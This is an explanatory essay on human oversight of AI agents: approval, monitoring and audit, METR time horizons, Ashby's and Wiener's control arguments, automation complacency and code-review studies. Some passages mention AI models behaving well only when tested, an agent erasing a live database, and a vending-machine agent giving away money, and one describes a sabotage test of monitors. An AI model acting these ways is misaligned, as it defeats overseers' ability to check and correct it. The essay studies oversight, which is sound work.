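# Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Systems and the Historical Record of Controlling Dangerous Technologies

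## What is human oversight of an AI system, and how autonomous have these systems become?

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to understand what the system is doing and to correct or stop it in time. For a program that sorts job applications or answers a question, oversight can be as simple as reading the output before acting on it. AI companies now also sell AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window where typed commands control a computer). An agent keeps acting between human decisions. Many people argue that oversight must improve as fast as these systems do, and that the history of other dangerous technologies gives little reason to expect that it will. To judge this argument, we need to know what a supervisor does and how much an agent can now do without one.

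Autonomy is how much an AI system does, and for how long, without a person deciding the next step. It depends partly on settings, since the same model can be set to ask permission for every command or to work unattended overnight. The model's abilities only put an upper limit on how much work a person can sensibly hand over. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) treats limited human oversight as part of what makes something an agent. That matches how businesses use agents, but it can make weak supervision seem inherent to them when it results from settings somebody chose.

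### Supervising a coding agent

Suppose a bug in a small online shop's checkout page charges some customers twice. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent searches the shop's code, edits two files and runs the tests. The tests fail because the test database contains stale records, so the agent writes a command to erase the database and build a fresh one. Programmers do this routinely, and it is normally harmless. But last week a colleague changed a settings file, and the database address in it is now that of the live database, which holds every order the shop has taken.

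If the programmer has set the agent to wait for approval before each action, the command appears on her screen and nothing happens until she presses a key. She can prevent the loss completely if she recognises the address, which takes knowledge of this particular shop more than programming skill. She needs to see the full command, because a summary such as "reset test data" would hide the address. She also needs a minute to read it and the authority to refuse, which in practice means that the agent has no other route to the database. Reviewing every command takes time, since an agent may run hundreds in an afternoon. People who have approved a long run of harmless requests also tend to stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

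The user may instead let the agent run and watch its commands as they appear, with a button to stop it. Monitoring suits problems that develop slowly, such as an agent that misreads a bug and spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong half of the program, but it is nearly useless against a command that erases a database in a second. She has to follow the steps at the speed they happen, which requires more knowledge than approving them does, because the agent doesn't pause while she looks something up. She also has to stay at her desk and have real power to stop the run, even when a colleague is waiting for the result.

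In an audit, someone reads the log and the changed files afterwards, perhaps the next morning. The reviewer has more time and can consult a database expert, but needs a complete record that the agent could not alter. The reviewer also needs the authority to repair the damage by restoring a backup, refunding customers or removing the agent's access, though deleted orders cannot be recovered if nobody kept a backup.

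Audit can, however, reveal harm that isn't apparent in any single step. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. A person reviewing those sales one at a time might well have approved them all.

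People can combine these methods. For example, the shop could let the agent read files freely, make it ask before deleting anything, and log its other actions.

### Who can see what, and who can stop it

The programmer is the user, the innermost layer of oversight. She sees the request, the commands and the edited files in her own session, and she can refuse a step, stop the run or discard the work. She cannot see how the developer trained the model or know whether the same agent has made the same mistake at other companies.

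The developer, the company that trained the model, may be able to find that out, as far as its privacy terms allow. Before release, it also does red teaming, deliberately trying to make the system fail or misbehave in order to find vulnerabilities, which are faults in software or an AI model that someone could use to cause harm. In ordinary software, the remedy is a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. With a model, the developer can retrain it, add safeguards, close an account or withdraw the model, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), it cannot do this for copies running on machines it does not control. The developer also lacks local knowledge, such as the fact that the address in the settings file belongs to the live database. Often another company has built the coding product on top of the developer's model, and Gardhouse and colleagues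 argue that agents widen the gaps in what each of these parties knows.

Public institutions, such as regulators and courts, have the strongest powers to oversee AI systems but the least information about what those systems do. They can ban a product, fine its maker or compel it to hand over documents. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators' existing tools rely on periodic checks, which leaves regulators badly placed to monitor agents or intervene while they act. Much of what officials know comes from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that outside knowledge of how far AI is automating AI research rests almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Outsiders invited in by a company can face limits too. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit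 that evaluates AI models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

The oversight gap is the amount by which all the layers of oversight together fall short of what a system needs. Its size depends on how much the system can do, and people have put more effort into measuring what systems can do than into measuring how well they are overseen.

### METR's time horizon

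METR also produces the best-known measure of what an agent can do unaided. The time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task, counted in the working time of a human expert, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, has them do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Then it runs an AI agent on each task six times, with automatic scoring and some human checking for cheating. Finally it fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

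p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4.

A model's chance of success can vary greatly among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

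Growth since then has been fast. The GPT-5 figure below comes from METR, the two Claude Opus figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Model | METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
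| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

That is at least a sevenfold rise in nine months. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, or grew by a factor of a little over three each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months, or a factor of eight each year. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that guess much too conservative.

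The last row reads "at least" because METR ran out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the new suite already held relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on it are unreliable. The Opus 4.6 estimate was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that Cotra reports as 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

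METR says the horizon measures task difficulty, but people often take it for the length of time an agent can run alone. Anthropic's essay makes this mistake when it reports METR's result as a finding that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR also says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This makes supervision harder than the misreading suggests, because a supervisor may receive two days' worth of a person's work in an afternoon.

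The trend in METR's time horizons appears more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, if comparable in size to the differences between individual people, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

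Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same factor can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to work out how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

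A bigger doubt is whether these estimates apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the METR-style horizon for the same model is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

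Some of this gap may come from the method. Naam converted his figures from another capability index instead of using METR measurements directly, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The objection has some force, because if nobody could complete one request in five, no system would reach 80% at any length. Still, method alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold when METR's own results point in the same direction. According to Newsroom America, the November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The long horizons therefore apply to well-specified work with checkable results, and an agent still needs a person much sooner on work that requires judgment.

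### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

The time horizon comes from tests, but Anthropic has also published figures on its models' work within the company. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that the company puts Claude's share of its code at 80% and that human code review now limits output.

The share of code an AI writes is a poor measure of its autonomy, though. Claude can write the code for a programmer who dictates every function, or for one who types a single sentence and leaves it to work unsupervised.

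Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic got this figure by having its own models rate how large a part Claude had played in the work. A "lead" rating still meant that Claude worked under human supervision. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) adds that no task was rated fully autonomous and that more than 90% were rated Level 3 or higher.

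The 26% figure is uncertain for several reasons. Claude models graded Claude's contribution, at a company with an obvious interest in the result. "Lead" is also a matter of judgment, since it is not obvious who led when a researcher picks the problem, rejects two attempts and accepts the third. More than 60% of tasks were rated Level 3 or higher but outside the "lead" category, so a slightly more generous rater could raise the figure considerably. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, because a consistent bias in the raters would affect both months. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures.

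Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, employees were building tools to make the agents' work visible and monitoring whole pipelines of it.

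## Why would oversight have to grow with capability?

A pocket calculator does more than an abacus, and nobody supervises it more closely. Greater capability does not by itself call for more oversight, so people who think it does for AI agents are relying on further claims, and they rarely state all of them. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. More capable AI systems act faster than weaker ones, and more of them act at once.
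2. People use them in more places.
3. Their mistakes do more damage, and the damage is harder to undo.
4. Their work is harder for a person to check.
5. They do not become reliable quickly enough to cancel out these changes.
6. Supervision stays close to the size that suited the weaker systems.

If all six hold, oversight covers a shrinking share of the risk as AI systems improve. To keep that share steady, people have to expand oversight or hold the systems back.

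Premises 2 and 3 depend largely on what people choose to do. The coding agent in the online shop could erase the order database only because somebody had left it with access. Premise 5 usually goes unstated, but the argument fails without it, because agents that acted ten times as often and made a tenth as many mistakes per action would make the same number of mistakes in total. Premise 6 concerns budgets and habits, which a company can change.

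The conclusion is close to a mainstream view among AI safety researchers. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that capabilities and deployment are rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. It also reports that companies released many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, which supports premise 2. The argument is much older than these systems.

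### Wiener on machines that act too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that this would take too long. If a machine finishes its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, criticism comes too late to matter. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can brake. He concluded that our understanding of machines should develop at the same pace as their performance.

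Wiener did not assume that the machine was cleverer than its makers. His main example was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen, although it could weigh only the factors he had given it.

He also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the knowledge of when to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. A supervisor who has a stop button but no readable record of the agent's actions is in much the same position.

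In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The factory does not have to run at electronic speed to be too fast for him, because the damage builds up faster than he learns of it. Claude's vending machine lost money in a similar way over a month of sales that were each unremarkable.

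Wiener wrote that if a machine's action is so "fast and irrevocable" that we cannot intervene in time, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. On this view, we can stay safe either by keeping the ability to intervene or by getting the purpose right beforehand. An automatic stop is a simpler safeguard, which he did not discuss in the article. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current in a fraction of a second without anybody having to understand the fault, and a rule that halted the factory at 10,000 unsold bottles would have saved its owner. Wiener's argument is therefore strongest where no simple automatic stop can detect the trouble.

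### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Four years earlier, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had put a limit on control into mathematical form. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, representing disturbances, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and then picks a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet, and the regulator tries to get the same outcome every time.

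Ashby added one condition, that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In other words, if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the results differ. The regulator can then hold the outcome steady only by moving to a new column for each new row, and after using every column once he has to let in a different outcome. With r rows and c columns, there must be at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby's own table had nine rows and three columns, so the regulator could not get below three. If we measure each number of possibilities (its "variety") by its logarithm, the law becomes

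V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Suppose an agent can go wrong in 64 ways, each of which needs its own correction, and its supervisor knows eight corrections. She can correct at most eight of the 64 faults, or one in eight. If new abilities raise the number of possible faults to 512, she can still correct only eight, or one in 64. Ashby also showed that a regulator's capacity as a channel of communication limits how much it can control. For a human reviewer, this capacity is roughly the number of commands she can read and tell apart in an hour. If that number is fixed, no reorganisation of her work can raise the limit on her control.

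People often quote the law in a stronger form, as the claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page by Heylighen and Joslyn, rejects this version because it leaves out buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to respond. With buffering K, the law becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

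Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. This is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in quite a complex environment. Ashby had also allowed that a simple defence can handle many different threats. He contrasted a fencer, who has to watch and parry every thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell protects it against bites and blows of every kind.

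For AI agents, K can be very large. If the programmer refuses any of thousands of different bad commands, the outcome is the same, that nothing happens, so the condition behind the simple version of the law doesn't hold. Taking away the agent's password for the live database works even better, because it blocks ways of erasing the orders that nobody has thought of. A supervisor can do either without matching the agent's skill, but she loses whatever useful work the agent would have done, and to refuse the right commands she still has to tell bad ones from good ones.

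Ashby's law also cannot show that more capable systems cause more kinds of trouble. Ashby stressed that it "owes nothing to experiment", because it is a theorem about how one can fill in a table. A more capable agent might well make fewer kinds of mistake than a less capable one. The law supports the view that premise 6 is dangerous if the number of problems that need separate responses rises and the buffering does not, which is an empirical question.

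Ashby listed some options for a regulator who faces more varied disturbances than he can handle. He can lower his standards, increase his capacity, or discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked. If the disturbances recur, he can also build a machine to do the regulating, as AI companies are now attempting with AI monitors.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, turned the argument into quantities a company could track. They wrote about the automation of AI research, but their terms fit other work too. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much an organisation could provide, given its monitoring tools and its people's time and expertise. Oversight achieved is how much it actually provides. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

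A company can have the capacity for oversight without achieving it, because it can own good monitoring tools and not use them to save time or money. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, better incentives might have helped more than better science.

Automation could narrow the gap. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time to check the results. Agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no human employee would tolerate. Agents may also come to make fewer errors than people. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may use the extra time to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

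Automating AI research can widen, as well as narrow, the gap between the oversight that AI systems need and the oversight they get. Agents produce more code and make more decisions per hour, and their results may rest on mathematics that the reviewers do not know. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code needed to spot mistakes. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision, because the next model may be a bigger jump in capability than the last.

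Listing these effects does not show which are larger, and Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how often AI-made errors escape human review. They propose 14 measurements to supply this and other missing data. The most direct one for the gap is to take a random sample of AI-made code and analyses, record how closely people reviewed each piece, and count the defects found later. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than it used to. Chan and colleagues rate this count as the most laborious of the oversight measurements for companies to collect. To measure capacity, a company could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of its research environment and see how often its monitoring catches the attempt.

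### What happens if agents' work doubles every six months

Without such data, we can only work through the argument with assumed growth rates. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day and its reviewers read every one. The number of actions then doubles every six months, while reviewing capacity grows by 20% a year. After two years, the agents take 16 times as many actions, or 16,000 a day. Reviewing capacity has grown by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so the reviewers can read 1,440 actions a day, or 9% of the total. At these rates, the share they can review falls by 70% each year.

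Better reliability may not make up for the growth in the number of actions. If one action in 1,000 was wrong at the start, the company had one mistake a day, and a reviewer looked at it. If the agents become ten times as reliable over the two years, they will make 1.6 mistakes a day, and reviewers who pick actions at random will look at about one mistake in eleven. Reliability would have to improve sixteenfold just to keep the number of mistakes at one a day.

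Reviewing only the risky actions helps much more. If only 5% of actions could do serious harm, there would be 800 of them a day after two years, and the reviewers could read them all with time to spare. The share of actions reviewed is therefore a poor guide to the share of risk covered. Six months later, however, there would be 1,600 risky actions a day, and the reviewers could read 1,577. The method also assumes that somebody can identify the risky actions beforehand, but the command that would have erased the shop's orders looked like a routine reset of test data.

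Reviewers can also judge the finished work instead of reading each action, and for large projects they have little choice. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's May 2026 announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. The run used 2.6 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute would take a person about 65 working years, though much of it was probably the same material fed to the models repeatedly. They complained that Google did not make clear whether anyone had approved, restarted or fixed anything along the way. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much oversight the project received.

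Chan and colleagues draw a hopeful comparison with programming. Programmers once wrote in assembly, a language very close to the machine's instructions. They now write in higher-level languages, and a compiler translates their code into instructions that almost nobody reads. This lets them build far more complex software that still does roughly what they intended.

### Does reliability remove the need to check?

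Programmers don't need to check a compiler's output because compilers very rarely make mistakes. If agents become that reliable, premise 5 is false, and supervision can shrink while capability grows. Supporters of this view can point to rising time horizons as evidence that agents fail less often on any given task.

However, an agent with a given time horizon at 50% success still fails about half the time on tasks of that length, which makes it far less reliable than a compiler. Average success can also rise without making an agent dependable. In February 2026 the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre, described a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. Two agents could each complete 90% of their tasks and still differ in reliability. One might always fail at the same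 tasks, so that its users soon learn to do those themselves, while the other fails at different tasks each time, so that users can't count on it to repeat a task it has completed before.

Agents built on the same model also share its faults. A thousand copies of one model might all misread a settings file in the same way, which a thousand programmers would not. *The red flag for AI?*, an essay that opposes human review of every AI decision, accepts that the same error repeated at scale is the distinctive risk of AI. Its proposed remedies are testing before deployment, live monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system.

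The reliability objection seems right for work that is repeated thousands of times and whose failures are noticed immediately. A company can count those failures and reduce its checking accordingly. The objection is much weaker for rare, destructive actions, because there are few past failures to count. People also find it hard to stay alert for errors that almost never happen.

### Can people hand over autonomy in steps?

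A company can withhold some of the powers an agent could use. It might let a new agent only read the shop's code, then propose changes, then make changes that a person approves, and finally publish small fixes on its own. The company would record failures at each stage and move to the next only if they stayed below a preset limit. This graduated autonomy challenges premises 2 and 3, because an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot erase it, however capable it is.

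The Singapore Consensus contains much of what such a scheme would need. Its ten principles for managing agents include validation at deployment, the ability to interrupt an agent, and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For the effects of AI on mental health, Bengio and colleagues recommend real-world trials with "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". The same approach could be applied to autonomy. A drug company tests a new compound on a few volunteers before it tries thousands of patients, and it does not skip a phase even when the compound looks powerful.

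Unlike a drug, an AI model changes every few months, and the old version's safety record may not apply to the new one. Some models can also detect when people are testing them, and a model that behaves well only under observation could pass every stage. Bengio and colleagues describe behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. A firm that waits for evidence may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

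Defenders of graduated autonomy can answer that they never meant promotion to be permanent. The company can send a new version back to an earlier stage, and can keep hard limits on access at every stage in case the tests were wrong. This is a good answer, and it makes the proposal the most practical of the alternatives. But defenders who give it accept most of the original argument, because agents still get more freedom only as fast as people can gather evidence about them. Oversight therefore still has to grow if anyone wants to use the new capabilities.

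### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect some of this caution to arise from the wider economy, whether or not anyone plans it. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and do not use "normal" to mean trivial. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their argument that a new capability affects society only after companies have turned it into products, users have learned to work with them, and organisations and laws have adapted. Each step takes time, even if the models improve quickly. Risks arise when people deploy AI, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to intervene before harm occurs.

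This challenges premise 2, because use spreads more slowly than capability grows, and premise 6, because supervisors can improve in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI systems without first ensuring that the systems have the right goals, and that such control does not look particularly hard to achieve. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The password that the agent does not have is a small example of such a limit.

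*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, objects that slow change can still be different in kind from anything earlier technologies brought. That is true, but it does not show that institutions would run out of time. A more serious problem is that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede. By their account, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees with them about slow effects on jobs but not about the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons. They propose to deal with misuse through resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

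The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads has jumped, which suggests that AI adoption has not been slow everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that an AI company is a very unusual workplace, but it is also one of the places where a failure of oversight could matter most.

Extra time helps only if institutions use it, and the bodies that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to learn how to supervise it. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow adoption is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Kapoor and Narayanan also blame "sclerosis in the federal government" for the lack of investment in resilience. Their argument shows that premise 6 could be false, but it gives less reason to think that the premise is false now.

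### Can people learn safety through use?

Advocates of gradual release go further and argue that holding systems back would weaken oversight. OpenAI calls releasing successive models and learning from each one "iterative deployment". Advocates believe people discover how a system fails mainly by using it, so supervisors learn something from each release and premise 6 is wrong. If a company kept its models secret until it was sure of them, the public would eventually face a much larger jump in capability, and nobody outside the company would have had practice with the earlier models.

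The record of forecasts gives this view some support. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most observers did not foresee chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users, or the delusions it seems to have fed in some of them. They add that AI manipulation of elections was widely predicted but had not happened when they wrote. They also cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions were very accurate about the technology but mostly not about its social effects. If even good forecasters miss the social effects, testing before release will probably miss some of them too.

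Still, Wiener's factory owner also learned through use, when he found that he should have stopped six months earlier. Learning works only if people notice the harm before it becomes ruinous and can act on the lesson before the next model replaces the one they learned it from. Advocates of gradual release can reply that it is meant to keep early mistakes small by starting with few users and limited powers. That works for a model the company still runs on its own servers, but not for one whose weights it has published, because the risks then spread, as Bengio and colleagues put it, "internationally and irreversibly".

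## How well do people supervise machines that usually work?

The number of actions reviewers can read is a poor measure of oversight unless they also recognise the harmful ones. Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a year, a person reviews every one, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers would miss 5 of the 50 harmful actions if they caught 90% of them, and 25 if they caught half.

The company would find it hard to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. At 30 seconds per action, a reviewer would come across about one harmful action in eight hours of reading, so someone who reports nothing all day may have been careless or had nothing to find.

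### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is so hard to supervise automated process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to automate. Operators do the remaining tasks, and also have to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Making a machine more reliable makes its operator's job harder. An operator who corrects several failures a day stays alert and in practice. When failures are rare, her attention drifts, and her skill fades because she does less of the work herself. When the machine does fail, she has little idea what it was doing just before. The remaining faults are also harder to fix than the earlier ones, because they are mostly ones the designer did not foresee. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems,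 which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

She based the claim about attention on the work of Norman Mackworth, who during the Second World War studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He sat people in front of a blank dial whose pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four during the second. After that they got only slightly worse. When they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, they kept up their early performance.

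Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm should do the monitoring, but asked who would notice if the alarm failed. The old way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down instrument readings, but she observed that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

Even an attentive reviewer may accept an automated system's suggestion when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Approval prompts can produce this effect because they always show the agent's decision first.

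Less attentive reviewers don't by themselves make a better machine more dangerous overall. Suppose the agents become ten times safer, so only 5 of the 50,000 actions are harmful instead of 50, while the reviewers go from catching 90% of harmful actions to catching half. Two or three harmful actions then get through, compared with 5 before. Inattention would cancel out the improvement only if the company also had its agents do much more, or gave them more dangerous powers because it still believed its reviewers caught 90%.

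### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path. The operator was looking down until about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

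The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

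Uber's safety plan depended on operators paying attention, but Uber had no working method of checking whether they were. A single crash cannot show how often operators stop watching, and the operator in this one was unusually inattentive.

### Do skills fade?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths on the screen. A study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of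 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so other changes at the centres, such as in the mix of patients or the workload, could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. She may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight and searched less actively when it was missing, a lapse of attention that would probably be easier to reverse. These doctors also weren't supervising a machine. But the study does suggest that routine help can quickly change how well experts do the same work unaided, and a supervisor has to be able to work unaided when the machine fails.

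### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can read before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. They did so in ten months, and by then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

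| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that received an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, even though the share with human comments in the table fell to 21%, because the total had grown so much. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

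This looks more like overload from the total volume of code than complacency about AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to approval.

Similarly, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably produced most of it.

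There are good reasons to doubt that quality suddenly dropped under the thinner review. At the company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Wilmers and colleagues' study of Anthropic found that engineers there deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum. However, He and colleagues warn that such measures miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain, which may cause no trouble for a year or more.

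*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers blamed fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews on more and larger pull requests, often from authors who had not taken proper care over them. The developers also said that AI reviewers helped by clearing away small problems. The software firm StrongDM has gone much further and instructs its agents that people must not review the code at all.

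### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this led to approval fatigue, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

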